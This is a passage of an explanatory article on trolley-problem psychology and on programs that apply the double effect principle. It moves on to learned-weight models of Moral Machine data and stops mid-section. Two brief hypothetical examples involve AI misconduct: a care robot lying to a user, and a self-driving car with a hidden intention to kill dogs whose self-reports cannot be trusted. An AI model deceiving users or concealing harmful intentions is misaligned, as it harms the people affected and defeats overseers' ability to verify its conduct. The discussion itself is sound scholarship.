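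Even a gap of 78 percentage points doesn't show that people use double effect. The shove differs from turning the train in at least two other ways. It involves physical contact, and it creates a new threat instead of redirecting an existing one. Hauser and colleagues therefore designed a second pair of cases based on Thomson's loop. In each case a man, Ned in one and Oscar in the other, can throw a switch that sends the train onto a side track, which rejoins the main track ahead of the five. A heavy man is standing on Ned's side track, and his body will stop the train. On Oscar's side track, a heavy object will stop the train, and a man happens to be standing in front of it. Both Ned and Oscar would save the five by throwing a switch, but only Ned needs the train to hit somebody.

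In Ned's case, 56% judged throwing the switch permissible, compared with 72% in Oscar's, so people seem to distinguish between a means and a side effect. But the gap was only 16 points, compared with 78 for the first pair, so something else must contribute a good deal to the objection to the shove.

The loop case is also difficult for a rule that returns yes or no. B is true for Ned, so Mikhail's rules forbid throwing the switch. They correctly predict that Ned will get less support than Oscar, but a majority still permitted his action. About half the participants in Mikhail's own data permitted it, as did a clear majority in the survey by Awad and colleagues. Support also differed by sex in the sample of Hauser and colleagues, where 49% of men and 61% of women permitted it.

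Philosophers don't agree on the loop either. Thomson thought that anyone who may turn the trolley in the switch case may also turn it in the loop, because an extra stretch of track could not make a major moral difference. Kamm also permits turning it. She argues that an agent can turn the trolley because it will hit the man, but not in order to hit him. Michael Otsuka rejects this distinction and concludes that turning the trolley is wrong. Ordinary verdicts on the loop are also unstable. *Putting the Trolley in Order* (Liao, Wiegmann and colleagues, 2012) found that people were more willing to permit the sacrifice right after reading the switch case than right after reading the footbridge case.

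A supporter of moral grammar could treat some of these answers as mistakes. Linguists distinguish competence, which is what speakers know, from performance, which is what they say when tired or distracted. Mikhail likewise bases his theory on considered judgements, the ones that best reflect the underlying ability. Demont sees a danger of circularity, because the psychologists who build the theory also decide which judgements count as evidence for it. They would need a test of good judgement that does not depend on whether the answer fits the rules. Martin argues that the theory also fails to explain differences between men and women and people's partiality towards the young, relatives and members of their own group. He concludes that either the grammar contains different rules from those Mikhail proposes, or moral judgement does not work like a grammar.

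### Whether people can state the rules

Hauser and colleagues also asked people to explain themselves. Of 597 people who had permitted turning the train and forbidden the shove, they set aside 267 who left the answer blank or added assumptions to the story, for example that a man's body can't stop a train. Only 30% of the other 330 gave a sufficient justification, even though any factual difference between the cases would do, whether or not it was morally relevant. The rest said things like "it was a gut feeling", or they appealed to the number of lives in one case and to the wrongness of killing in the other without reconciling the two. Even among people who had read some moral philosophy, only 41% gave a sufficient justification, against 27% of those who hadn't.

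The loop cases gave a more striking result, but from much weaker data. Only 5.8% of people who saw both cases in one session judged them differently. The researchers therefore wrote to people who had earlier given half of the expected pattern, by forbidding Ned's action or permitting Oscar's, and asked them about the other case about 20 weeks later on average. Of the 207 who replied, 68 completed the pattern. After exclusions, 23 justifications remained to assess, and three of them were sufficient.

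These numbers are small, and the procedure makes it hard to tell an unstated rule from a change of mind over several months. The 5.8% could also mean either that people have a rule about means but suppress it to look consistent, or that they decide on reflection that the difference between Ned and Oscar is unimportant.

The claim that people can't state their rules also seems true of only some rules. Cushman, Young and Hauser (2006), in *The role of conscious reasoning and intuition in moral judgment*, studied three possible principles: that harming by action is worse than harming by omission, that harm as a means is worse than harm as a side effect, and that harm through physical contact is worse than harm without it. Participants judged 32 scenarios each, and a quarter of them had some formal education in moral philosophy. Participants generally explained their verdicts by appealing to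 the principles about action and contact, but not to the one about means. So double effect, the principle about means, is the best candidate for an unstated rule.

### Emotion and personal force

The Harvard psychologist Joshua Greene explains the verdicts differently. On his dual-process account, the thought of pushing someone to his death triggers a rapid emotional response against it, while slower, deliberate reasoning favours saving the larger number. The thought of flipping the switch triggers only a weak emotional response, so the reasoning usually prevails. In 2001, Greene and colleagues scanned people's brains as they considered dilemmas. Those the researchers classed as "personal", such as the footbridge, produced more activity in areas associated with emotion. In a later experiment, a distracting task slowed people when they gave utilitarian verdicts but not when they gave the opposite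 ones.

Mikhail, in *Any Animal Whatever*, replies that Greene overlooked that almost all the "personal" dilemmas described violent crimes. Of the 25 scenarios, 22 described what would at first sight be purposeful battery or intentional homicide, and two more involved rape or sexual battery. The brain activity may therefore show how people react to violent crimes, which they can only do after recognising what the agent has done. Hauser and colleagues also say that an unconscious analysis of the act and an emotional response could both contribute to a verdict, perhaps at different times. On this view, Greene and Mikhail are partly describing different stages of the same process.

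*Pushing Moral Buttons* (2009), by Greene, Cushman and colleagues, poses a more direct threat to a rule based on intention. The researchers varied how the man leaves the footbridge. Roughly a third of participants approved of pushing him, whether the agent used his hands or a pole. Roughly six in ten approved of dropping him through a trapdoor by throwing a switch, whether the agent stood next to him or far away. The researchers concluded that the important factor was personal force, rather than touch or distance. Personal force is present when the agent's own muscles produce the force that acts on the victim.

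A rule based only on intention can't distinguish these versions, because the man's body is the means of stopping the trolley in all of them. Yet most people approved of the trapdoor and disapproved of the push.

Personal force did not settle the matter alone. In another case, the agent has to run along a narrow footbridge to reach a switch and will knock a man off on the way. This involves personal force, but the man's fall does nothing to save the five, and about four in five participants approved. Greene, Cushman and colleagues concluded that personal force matters only when the harm is a means. If F is "the agent uses personal force on the victim", their results and those of Hauser and colleagues look like this:

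| Case | B (battery is a means) | F (personal force) | Approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch | false | false | 89% (Hauser and colleagues) |
| Loop, with the man as the obstacle | true | false | 56% (Hauser and colleagues) |
| Trapdoor | true | false | about 60% (Greene, Cushman and colleagues) |
| Knocking a man off on the way to a switch | false | true | about 80% (Greene, Cushman and colleagues) |
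| Footbridge | true | true | 11% (Hauser and colleagues), about a third (Greene, Cushman and colleagues) |

A short binary rule fits the majority verdict in every row. An act is permissible if and only if "S and not (B and F)" is true, where S again means "fewer people die if the agent acts". Mikhail's rules correspond roughly to "S and not B", which does not match the majority verdict for the loop or the trapdoor. The longer rule still gives the same verdict for the loop and the switch, although their approval rates are 33 points apart.

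Mikhail could try to explain the effect of personal force by the number of batteries. Pushing a man involves touching and throwing him as well as causing the collision, and people may object more strongly to three batteries than to one. Their judgement would then depend on how many batteries an act involves, whereas the rule Mikhail proposes forbids an act for a single intentional battery.

Later work mostly supports the finding about personal force. Bago, Kovacs and colleagues (2022), in *Situational Factors Shape Moral Judgements in the Trolley Dilemma*, repeated the experiments with more than 20,000 people in 45 countries, grouped into Western, Southern and Eastern clusters. Personal force made sacrifices less acceptable in all three. In the Western cluster, its effect again depended on whether the harm was a means. In the other two, the evidence for this combined effect was inconclusive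 and varied with which participants the researchers excluded. A rule based on intention alone therefore omits a factor that affects judgements in all three clusters, and "S and not (B and F)" has firm support mainly in the Western one.

Intention still has some effect on moral judgements. In *The Means/Side-Effect Distinction in Moral Cognition*, Feltz and May (2017) combined 101 published and unpublished studies covering about 24,000 people. Participants judged harm as a means more severely than harm as a side effect, but the size of the difference depended mainly on whether the agent harmed the victim through personal contact.

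### Whether the rules justify the verdicts

As Königs argued, a rule that predicts people's verdicts still needs a justification. Demont applies this point to the stages that lead to the act tree. Saying that the push causes a death and that the death is bad does not settle what anyone ought to do. On his reading, an "ought" appears only when Mikhail adds the legal definition of battery, and Mikhail has not explained how people acquire that concept. If it is innate, it is hard to see what evidence would confirm that a small child understands battery as touching without hypothetical consent.

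Königs distinguishes optimistic from pessimistic solutions to the trolley problem. An optimistic solution justifies the differing verdicts by identifying a morally relevant difference between the cases. A pessimistic solution involves accepting that there is no such difference and giving up at least some of the verdicts.

*Ethical intuitionism and the linguistic analogy* (Schwind 2017) defends the view that a moral theory should reflect the convictions of mature moral agents, and argues that Mikhail's results partly vindicate the theory of W. D. Ross, a British philosopher who started from such convictions. Anyone who shares this view of moral theory can treat a well-confirmed moral grammar as evidence about right and wrong. Sinhababu (2013), by contrast, uses experimental results to argue against double effect. Cushman and Greene (2011) also distrust the way philosophers arrive at such principles.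 Ordinary people often have an emotional reaction first and then invent a principle to fit it, and a philosopher who adjusts a principle until it matches the intuitions about each case may be doing much the same. Joshua Knobe's finding that people's moral opinion of an outcome affects whether they call it intentional raises a related worry about the act tree itself.

The experiments on personal force make pessimism more attractive, because hardly anyone believes it matters morally whether the force comes from the agent's muscles or from a trapdoor. But they don't show which verdict to give up. If we dismiss the reaction against pushing, as Greene wants, the push becomes permissible along with the trapdoor. A defender of double effect can say that both agents use the man's body to stop a trolley, and that a switch makes this easier to overlook. On that view both acts are wrong, and a program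 that followed Mikhail's rules would be right to forbid the trapdoor even though most participants approved of it.

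## Programs that apply the double effect principle to trolley cases

To apply Mikhail's rules, a machine needs something like his act tree, which records what causes what and what the agent intends. Between the late 2000s and 2017, several groups of computer scientists wrote programs that apply double effect to trolley cases. All of them permit throwing the switch, but they differ a good deal in how much of the act tree the programmer has to specify by hand.

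### Labelling a killing as intentional

In *Modelling Morality with Prospective Logic*, Pereira and Saptawijaya describe one of the earliest programs that apply the double effect principle to trolley cases. It is a logic program, a list of rules that each state that something is true if certain other things are true. It also contains a hypothesis for each possible act, which it can adopt to derive the act's consequences. In the switch case, the hypotheses are "watching" and "throwing the switch". The program derives that five people die if the agent watches, and that one person dies and the five survive if the agent throws the switch.

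Two filters then narrow down the endings. A constraint removes any ending that involves an intentional killing. A preference rule compares the remaining endings and removes those with more deaths. If the numbers are equal, it removes the ending in which the agent acts and keeps the one in which the agent only watches.

Pereira and Saptawijaya ran the program on six cases that Mikhail had used.

| Case | What saves the five | Verdict on acting |
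|---|---|---|
| Switch | The trolley leaves their track | permissible |
| Footbridge | A man's body, after the agent shoves him | impermissible |
| Loop | A man's body on the looping side track | impermissible |
| Man in front | A heavy object on the side track, with a man standing in front of it | permissible |
| Trapdoor | A man's body, after the agent drops him by throwing a switch | impermissible |
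| Collapsing bridge | The bridge itself, which falls with a man on it | permissible |

"Permissible" here means that an act passes both filters. In the switch case, the preference rule removes watching, so throwing the switch is the only permissible option. The program therefore can't represent Thomson's view that the passer-by may turn the trolley but doesn't have to.

Pereira and Saptawijaya, relying on Mikhail's summary of the evidence, report that the verdicts match those of most people. But the surveys in the previous section found majorities in favour of acting in both the loop and trapdoor cases, so two of the six verdicts follow the principle rather than majority opinion.

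The results depend on how the program decides that a killing is intentional. In the footbridge case it uses this rule:

end(save_men, i_kill(N)) <- human(X), stop_train(X), kill(N)

In English, the first rule is that the five are saved by an intentional killing if a human stops the trolley and somebody dies. Another rule labels the killing as unintentional if a rock or a bridge stops the trolley. This is a neat shortcut, because whatever stops the trolley in these cases is also the means of rescue. But the first rule doesn't refer to what the agent wants.

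The shortcut would also fail in the switch case if the workman were heavy enough to stop the trolley. His death would then count as intentional, even though the five are safe as soon as the trolley turns. The switch program avoids this because a different rule labels any death that results from turning the trolley as unintentional. So the programmer has decided the most disputed question about the case before the program runs.

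Pereira and Saptawijaya also had to change the preference rule for one version of the footbridge case, in which either a man or a rock is next to the agent and a single program covers both possibilities. The constraint removes shoving the man, which leaves watching beside the man, watching beside the rock and shoving the rock. The usual preference rule would compare all three and remove both kinds of watching, because shoving the rock kills nobody. That would leave no answer for an agent with only the man beside him. Their new rule removes watching only when there is a rock to shove. It gives the right result, but it refers specifically to the rock and is useless for any other case.

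### Triple effect

The loop case led Pereira and Saptawijaya to try a second principle, triple effect, which is Kamm's distinction from the previous section. It allows acting because a harm will occur but forbids acting in order to bring it about. On Kamm's account, turning the trolley onto the loop removes the original threat to the five but creates a new one, since the trolley would come round and hit them from the other side. The man's body will remove this new threat, so she thinks the agent can turn the trolley without aiming to hit him.

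To model this, the program includes a loop that may already have a man on it. If the loop is empty, the agent can turn the trolley and then shove a man into its path. The program now labels a killing as intentional only if the agent put the man on the track. It permits turning the trolley when the man is already there but forbids turning it and then shoving him in front of it.

Switching principles required only a small change to the program, which is an advantage of writing moral rules separately from the facts. However, the change settles a philosophical disagreement by definition. A programmer who rejected Kamm's distinction, as Otsuka does, would put the old label back, and running the program could not show who was right.

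### Deriving the means from a chain of events

Berreby, Bourgne and Ganascia (2015), in *Modelling Moral Reasoning and Ethical Responsibility with Logic Programming*, object to these labels. They argue that the earlier program builds the moral answer into its description of each case, and that nothing in "human", "stops the train" and "kills" shows whether a killing is intentional. They wanted to describe the world without moral terms and then apply a separate set of moral rules to that description.

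Their description uses the event calculus, a logic for stating which facts an event makes true or false. A train moves along numbered sections of track. If it reaches a section with people on it, it crashes into them, and the crash kills them and stops the train. Five people are on section 4 of the main track and one is on section 3 of the side track. An onlooker is standing on a bridge. The agent can push him onto section 2 of the main track or throw a switch, so one model includes both familiar acts.

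In the moral rules, an event is undesirable if it takes away something a person has a right to, such as staying alive. One rule makes an act impermissible if it causes an undesirable event that prevents another. The program rejects the push because the train hits the onlooker on section 2 and stops, which prevents it from hitting the five on section 4. After the switch, the train also hits somebody, but this crash prevents nothing because the train has already left the main track, and the program permits the switch. If the five and the one change places, it rejects the switch as well.

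The program derives from ordinary facts about trains that the onlooker's death is a means. This is a clear improvement, because nobody had to label either killing. But the program treats using something as a means and intending it as the same thing, so it can't represent Kamm's distinction. Berreby and colleagues leave triple effect for future work.

### Deleting everything that mentions the victim

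Govindarajulu and Bringsjord (2017), in *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect*, represent intentions explicitly, using a logic with special operators for what an agent knows, believes, intends and ought to do. They argue that simpler logics lead to errors when used to represent these. For example, suppose a detective knows that the owner of the knife is the killer, but does not know that Moe, who owns it, is the killer. Ordinary first-order logic allows us to replace "the owner of the knife" with "Moe", since they are the same person, which leads to the false conclusion that she knows Moe is the killer.

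Their conditions appear below in simplified notation. Γ is everything in the program's description of the situation, ⊢ means "proves" and ⊬ means "does not prove". I means "the agent intends", O means "the agent ought", μ is utility, and b ▷ g means that b is a means to g.

| Condition | In words | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| F1 | The act α is not forbidden | Γ ⊬ O(not α) |
| F2 | The net utility of its effects, up to a time limit H, is above a threshold γ | Γ ⊢ Σμ(effects it starts) − Σμ(effects it ends) > γ |
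| F3a | The agent intends at least one good effect | Γ ⊢ I(g) for some good effect g |
| F3b | The agent intends no bad effect | Γ ⊬ I(b) for every bad effect b |
| F4 | No bad effect is a means to a good one | Γ ⊢ not (b ▷ g) for all bad effects b and good effects g |

An act complies with double effect if and only if it meets all of these conditions. F1 and F3b require only that the program cannot prove a violation, so an act can wrongly pass if the programmer forgets to record a prohibition or a malicious intention.

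F4 requires a test for whether one effect is a means to another. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord delete every formula that mentions the people or things involved in the bad effect, then check whether the good effect still follows. If it does, the bad effect is a side effect.

In their version of the trolley problem, two people, P₁ and P₂, are at positions 4 and 5 on the main track. In the switch scenario, a third person, P₃, is at position 3 on the side track, and the agent can divert the trolley when it reaches position 3 on the main track. Deleting everything about P₃ empties the side track, but the trolley still turns and P₁ and P₂ still survive, so P₃'s death is a side effect. In the footbridge scenario, the agent pushes P₃ onto position 3 of the main track. Deleting P₃ leaves nobody to push, so the trolley carries on to positions 4 and 5. P₁ and P₂ are no longer saved, so P₃'s death is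 a means and the push fails F4.

A death has a utility of −1 in both scenarios, everything else has 0, and the threshold γ is 0.5. Saving two people when one dies is enough to pass F2. The push also passes F1 and F3, so F4 alone accounts for the different verdicts.

The program is fast, taking a little over four seconds to analyse both scenarios, whose descriptions contain 39 and 38 formulas. Simulating the switch scenario took 0.59 seconds without the act and 1.12 seconds with it, and simulating the footbridge scenario took 0.60 and 0.80 seconds. Checking F1 and F3 took 0.57 seconds for both scenarios together. Checking F4 took 0.49 seconds for the switch and 0.055 seconds for the footbridge.

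Govindarajulu and Bringsjord acknowledge that their program cannot handle uncertainty. They also list a further condition, that the agent would rather not be in the situation at all, but they don't automate it because it requires difficult reasoning about what the agent would want if things were different. Provability in a logic this expressive is undecidable in general, so they expect efficiency problems in larger cases.

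The programmers also supply the duty to save P₁ and P₂ as a premise. The program derives the agent's intention from this duty, and the programmers did not include any desire for P₃ to die in the description, so the agent who pushes P₃ passes the test for good intentions.

This makes their treatment of triple effect puzzling. They say it allows harm as a means if the agent does not explicitly intend the harm, and they call their version of double effect stricter because of its condition about means. If triple effect is therefore their double effect without F4, it permits the push, since F4 was the only condition the push failed. But Kamm's principle is supposed to forbid the push. To get her verdict, the programmer would have to add that the agent intends the trolley to hit P₃, much as Pereira and Saptawijaya did with their label.

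### Two problems with the deletion test

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord call their definition of a means "far from perfect" and point out that it becomes unintuitive when the two effects involve the same objects. Thomson's nail file example, from the first section, shows how this can produce the wrong verdict. Suppose the passer-by can work the switch only with a nail file that belongs to P₃, the workman on the side track, and the program describes it as "P₃'s nail file". Deleting everything that mentions P₃ also deletes the file. Without the file the switch doesn't work, so the rescue no longer follows, and the test classifies the workman's death as a means of saving the others. But the rescue requires only his file, not his death or even his presence on the track.

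In *From Logic Programming to Machine Ethics*, Saptawijaya and Pereira describe a test that avoids this by removing the harmful event but leaving the person in place. The test is whether the five would have died if the trolley had not hit the man. If so, the collision is a means. Without the harmful event, the nail file would still exist, so the workman's death would count as a side effect.

Saptawijaya and Pereira apply their test to a loop case in fog. The agent can see only part of the side track and believes it is straight. If it were, turning the trolley would be enough to save the five, so hitting the man would be a side effect and double effect would permit the act. When the fog clears, he sees that the track loops back. The program updates his description of the situation. Saving the five now depends on hitting the man, so the same act becomes impermissible. He can still justify having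 turned the trolley by pointing out that it was permissible given what he knew.

They also describe a program that, unlike the 2017 one, handles uncertainty about intentions. In their example, a jury knows that a man died and that the defendant was on the bridge, but nobody saw a shove. The program calculates the probability of an intentional shove from evidence about whether the defendant was running and whether the bridge was slippery, and it returns a guilty verdict only if that probability is at least 0.95. Someone still has to provide the probabilities used in the calculation.

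The other problem is that checking whether a machine complies with double effect requires knowing its intentions as well as its behaviour. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord imagine two self-driving cars that must each hit either a human or a dog. Both hit the dog, but one has learned to like killing dogs and intends to do so whenever it can, so only the other complies with double effect. We could ask a machine to report its intentions, but we would then be relying on its honesty. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord conclude that compliance is impossible to verify if the machine is a complete black box.

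### The heaviest man in the boat

HERA, the robot software that the section on counting lives described, has a double effect formula alongside its utilitarian one. Lindner and colleagues require an act a to meet five conditions:

1. The act itself is good or neutral: u(a) ≥ 0.
2. The agent intends no consequence with negative utility.
3. The agent intends at least one consequence with positive utility.
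4. No consequence with negative utility is a but-for cause of one with positive utility.
5. The utilities of the consequences that the act causes add up to more than 0.

A but-for cause is something without which the effect would not have happened. The program tests for one by setting the supposed cause to false, leaving the other equations unchanged and checking whether the effect disappears. In the switch case, the workman's death is not a but-for cause of the rescue, because the five survive even when the program sets his death to false. The agent intends only the rescue, and the utilities add up to 4, as before, so the formula permits the act.

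The formula also forbids the care robot's lie to Mr Smith, which the utilitarian principle required. His false belief motivates him to exercise, which makes him healthy. If we change the model so that he doesn't hold the false belief, he is no longer healthy, so the false belief, a bad consequence, is a means to his good health.

In the boat case, four people will drown unless the crew throws the heaviest of them overboard. HERA's double effect formula permits this, even though the crew appears to be using the man's death to save the other three. Lindner and colleagues explain that throwing him overboard is not a but-for cause of his death, because otherwise the boat would have sunk and he would have drowned with everybody else.

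Berreby and colleagues had already criticised but-for tests for cases with this structure. In their example, Suzy throws a rock and shatters a bottle. Billy was standing by with another rock and would have shattered the bottle if she had not. Her throw is not a but-for cause, since the bottle would have broken anyway, but it would be odd to say she didn't break it. By the same reasoning, the crew killed the man even though the sea would soon have done so. We may still think the act permissible because he loses so little by it, but that is a different justification.

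HERA would permit the throw even if the throw counted as a cause of the man's death. The sum in the fifth condition would then include his death, but −1 + 3 is still positive. His death would not count as a means either, because in the equations the survival of the other three depends on throwing him, not on his dying. They survive even if we set his death to false.

The programmer's choice of equations matters just as much in the footbridge case. If the programmer writes that the push kills the man and that the five die unless the agent pushes, the equations are identical to those for the switch, and the formula permits the push. If the programmer instead writes that the five die unless the man dies, his death becomes a but-for cause of the rescue, and the formula forbids the push. A more accurate model would include the collision as a separate event that kills the man and stops the trolley.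 His death is then a side effect again, and the formula permits the push unless the programmer gives the collision a negative utility. Mikhail's rules avoid this difficulty because they apply to the battery rather than the death.

Doing nothing is also a problem for HERA. Lindner and colleagues model refraining as an act without consequences, so the third condition, applied literally, would forbid it because the agent has no good consequence to intend. They call refraining in the switch case permissible in one place but classify the principle as not applicable in another. Anyone using the program to decide what to do on the footbridge would need to settle this, because refraining is the only alternative to pushing.

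*Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)* (2024) discusses Juno, a re-implementation of HERA that includes double effect among its ethical theories.

### The complaint that the programs encode an error

A utilitarian may question why a machine should reason like this. *Human errors, human values*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes the work on prospective logic as an effort to "cripple a reasoning system by encoding human irrationality into its logic". If the program had no constraint on intentional killing and its preference rule counted all deaths equally, it would always save the larger number.

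The post also raises the more general problem that we need a way to tell values from errors before we encode human values in a machine. Knowing why an attitude evolved does not settle which it is. The desire to punish criminals may have evolved to reduce crime, and many people would call it an error to punish when a painless alternative works better. But the desire for sex evolved for reproduction, and few people would call it an error to want sex without children.

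One reply is that programmers can encode a principle without endorsing it. Saptawijaya and Pereira say they want to show that logic programming can express the principles they model, not to defend those principles or resolve the dilemmas. A program written for this purpose is mistaken only if it misrepresents double effect. The complaint matters more if someone wants to use the program in a machine that makes real decisions.

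Several readers of the post defended the rule itself. One argued that people who believe an unethical act will serve the greater good are usually wrong. Somebody who tried to push a man off a bridge would probably end up struggling with him and lose the chance to shout a warning to the people on the track. Another pointed out that rules are quicker to apply than a full calculation. These are good utilitarian reasons for giving a real machine a rule against pushing people, but they don't justify these programs' verdicts, because in the programs the push is certain to work.

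The complaint also assumes what it needs to prove. A third reader suggested that we should call our intuitions mistaken when they differ between two exactly analogous cases, such as a trolley and an underground train. That is sensible, but people disagree about whether the switch and the footbridge are analogous. A utilitarian treats them as analogous because he compares only the outcomes, but someone who thinks it matters whether we use a person as a means does not. The post suggests that people would first have to agree that only utilitarian ethics is valid. The complaint gives anyone who rejects that view no reason to think that the programs encode an error.

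### Newer work, and who writes the formulas

Much of the logic-based research on machine ethics from 2025 and 2026 deals with problems that the earlier programs left unsolved, and little of it concerns double effect in trolley cases.

*Hyperintensional Intention* (2025) explains that standard logics of intention suffer from a "problem of side-effects", in that they can count effects an agent only foresees as intended. Many imply that an agent who intends something also intends whatever follows from it. Even weaker versions treat two statements as interchangeable if they are true in exactly the same circumstances. In the switch case, the trolley takes the side track if and only if it hits the workman, and the agent knows this. If a logic treated these two statements as interchangeable, it would imply that an agent who intends to send the trolley down the side track also intends the collision,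 and double effect would then forbid throwing the switch. A program that reasons about intentions therefore needs a logic that can distinguish the two.

*Formalizing the Moral Evaluation of Speech Acts* (2026) keeps moral rules and facts separate, as Berreby and colleagues wanted. Its program evaluates lies, using Jean-Paul Sartre's story *The Wall* as an example. The rules for classifying and evaluating statements stay the same between scenarios, and only the facts and utilities change. The program also compares speaking with staying silent and evading the question, so it isn't limited to the two options of a trolley case. *Formalizing Kantian Ethics* (2026) extends the logical approach to another moral theory, with a logic for Kant's formula of universal law.

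Other researchers use language models to write the formulas. *Logic-Parametric Neuro-Symbolic NLI* (2026) has them translate sentences about ethical cases, including cases of euthanasia, into a logic of obligation and then into code for Isabelle, a program that checks proofs. In *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026), a language model extracts dilemmas from four classical works and writes each one as a premise P and two duties, D₁ and D₂. A solver called Z3 then checks three things:

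P and D₁ can both be true.

P and D₂ can both be true.

P, D₁ and D₂ cannot all be true.

A dilemma passes if the agent can fulfil either duty but not both, and 156 of 185 candidates passed. The footbridge case would pass with "save the five" as D₁ and "do not kill the man" as D₂. The solver can confirm that these duties conflict, but it can't determine which should take priority or check whether the language model described the original story correctly.

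Some projects give a language model the principle in ordinary English instead of formulas. *Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas* (2026) includes a written constitution for a "deontological agent". One article forbids harm as a means or an end but potentially allows it as a foreseen side effect. *CORDA* (2026) gives language models the footbridge case with a ranked list of rules, which first prohibits direct physical harm to humans and then prescribes minimising the number of people harmed. The ranking clearly forbids the push. In the switch case, the model would have to decide whether diverting a trolley onto somebody counts as "direct" harm, whereas the older programs had an explicit rule for this kind of question.

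The older programs show that a computer can apply the double effect principle once somebody has supplied the causes and intentions. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord's program took 0.055 seconds to find that the push uses a death as a means, after they had written 38 formulas to describe the scene. A language model could perhaps write those formulas today. Its formulas would then also determine whether the collision counts as a harm or only the death does, which can change whether a program like HERA classifies the push as permissible.

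## The view that verdicts come from learned weights

Somebody had to write the rules for the programs in the previous section. A rival approach is to infer from people's verdicts how much weight they gave each feature of a situation. Its supporters agree that moral judgement is computable, but they doubt that a short list of rules describes it, because a feature can affect a verdict without settling it.

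### What experience teaches about shoving people

In *Moral Learning*, the philosopher Peter Railton (2017) argues that people acquire moral intuitions through the same general processes they use to learn how the physical and social world works. Supporters of a moral grammar, by contrast, think that some moral rules are innate.

One of Railton's arguments, which comes from David Hume, is that something other than rules has to connect rules to experience. Someone born with a rule against battery would still have to recognise an act of battery, and if that took a second rule, he would need a third to apply the second. Railton thinks general learning can make the connection. He also cites experiments on rats that had explored a maze. While the rats rested, their brain activity traced routes through it, including short cuts they had never taken. If learning can prepare an animal for routes it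 has never tried, it might also allow people to judge cases they have never met, an ability that supporters of a moral grammar take as evidence of underlying rules.

Railton then considers a proposal by the psychologist Fiery Cushman about the footbridge case. Some learning stores a value for an action in a familiar situation, so that the learner doesn't have to think through the consequences each time. Railton flips the light switch whenever he starts down his cellar stairs, even when he is going to replace the burnt-out bulb. Most people have learned that violent shoving is bad, and the thought of a shove may trigger this stored value even when the shove would save five people. They have no comparable experience of railway switches. This would explain why personal force matters so much in the experiments.

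Railton doubts that this is the full explanation. Stored values change with experience, if slowly, yet philosophers who have thought about trolleys for years still find the shove worse. He also gave his students a new case, in which a suicide bomber is running towards the closing doors of a crowded bus and the agent can push a large man, who is getting off, onto the bomber. The bomb will then kill those two on the pavement instead of the bomber and five passengers. The agent survives either way. Of 42 students, 70% said to push the man and 28% said not to.

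The short rule from the section on unstated rules, "S and not (B and F)", forbids this push, because the agent uses his own muscles and the man's body is the means of rescue. So a rule that fitted the majority in five cases fails in a sixth. The evidence is thin, since it comes from an informal poll of one class, and Railton points out that the bus case differs from the footbridge in many ways. He suspects that people have learned a detailed model of what different actions lead to, and that their intuitions reflect it. But he does not specify what this model contains, so nobody could have used it to predict that 70% would approve.

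### Forty million decisions about a crashing car

To estimate how much each feature counts, researchers need far more cases than philosophers usually discuss. *The Moral Machine Experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) collected them through an online game about self-driving cars, launched in June 2016. In each scenario, the car's brakes have failed and it can stay on course or swerve. In one example, staying on course kills two elderly men and an elderly woman who are crossing against the signal, while swerving kills the car's passengers, a man, a woman and a boy. Players click on the outcome they think the car should choose.

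Players saw thirteen scenarios per session. One was entirely random, and two focused on each of six features: the characters' sex, age, fitness, social status, species (human or pet) and number. The game also varied whether the car had to swerve to save a group, whether one group was inside the car, and whether the pedestrians were crossing legally. Each group had one to five members, drawn from twenty types of character, which allowed about 26 million scenarios. The game gathered 39.6 million decisions from more than two million people in 233 countries and territories.

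Players most strongly preferred to spare humans over pets, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. The probability of being spared was 0.49 higher for younger characters than for older ones, so in a straight choice between a younger and an older group, the younger group survives roughly three times in four. Players only weakly preferred to spare pedestrians over passengers and to stay on course.

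About 493,000 players also gave their age, sex, income, education, politics and religion. None of these characteristics reversed the direction of a preference, but preferences differed more between countries. Awad and colleagues grouped 130 countries into three clusters. The preference for the young was weaker in the Eastern cluster, which includes Japan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia, and stronger in the Southern one, which consists largely of Latin America and places with French influence. The Southern cluster also had a weaker preference for humans over pets and a stronger one for women. Players from poorer countries with weaker legal institutions were more tolerant of people who crossed illegally.

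The players chose to take part, so they aren't a representative sample of their countries. The scenarios also left out uncertainty about each person's fate, errors such as the car mistaking a child for an adult, and characters who were the player's spouse or relative.

Simple rules could produce the figure for age even if nobody weighed age against other features. Suppose 49% of players always spared the younger group, and the other 51% ignored age and so chose the younger group half the time. The younger group would survive in about 75% of choices, which is what the experiment found. An average over millions of people therefore can't show whether any one of them was weighing features or following a rule.

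### From features to a probability

Kim, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2018), in *A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making*, describe a simple weighted model of these choices. Each feature f of the characters who survive has a weight w, and the value u of an outcome is the weighted sum:

u = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + w₃f₃ + …

If U is the value of swerving minus the value of staying on course, the probability that a person chooses to swerve is:

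P(swerve) = 1 / (1 + e^(−U))

When the two outcomes have equal value, U is 0 and the probability is 50%. The probability approaches 100% as U grows and 0% as it falls.

Suppose that each person saved adds 1 to an outcome's value, a child adds a further 0.6, each person crossing on red subtracts 0.5, and swerving subtracts 0.3. These weights are invented for illustration. Two adults are in the car's path and a child is in the other lane. Swerving saves the adults and has a value of 2 − 0.3 = 1.7. Staying on course saves the child and has a value of 1 + 0.6 = 1.6. The difference is 0.1, so we would expect about 52% of people to swerve. The table shows what happens if the adults are crossing on red and if there are more of them.

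| People in the car's path | Value of swerving | Value of staying | U | Probability of swerving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two adults, no signal | 1.7 | 1.6 | 0.1 | 52% |
| Two adults crossing on red | 0.7 | 1.6 | −0.9 | 29% |
| Three adults crossing on red | 1.2 | 1.6 | −0.4 | 40% |
| Four adults crossing on red | 1.7 | 1.6 | 0.1 | 52% |

Crossing on red makes the adults less likely to be saved, but adding two more adults offsets this, so no single feature is decisive here. A binary rule such as "never sacrifice people who are crossing legally" could not reproduce this gradual change.

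The two approaches are more similar than they seem, though. A real car has to choose one action, so its programmer would probably have it take the option with the higher probability, which turns the model back into a yes-or-no rule. Logic circuits can carry out the arithmetic, as they can for the utilities in HERA. The main differences are that the weights come from people's choices rather than a programmer's assumptions, and that the model's output distinguishes a near tie from an overwhelming majority.

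### Models fitted to the data

Between 2017 and 2019, three groups of researchers fitted weighted models to the Moral Machine data, each for a different purpose.

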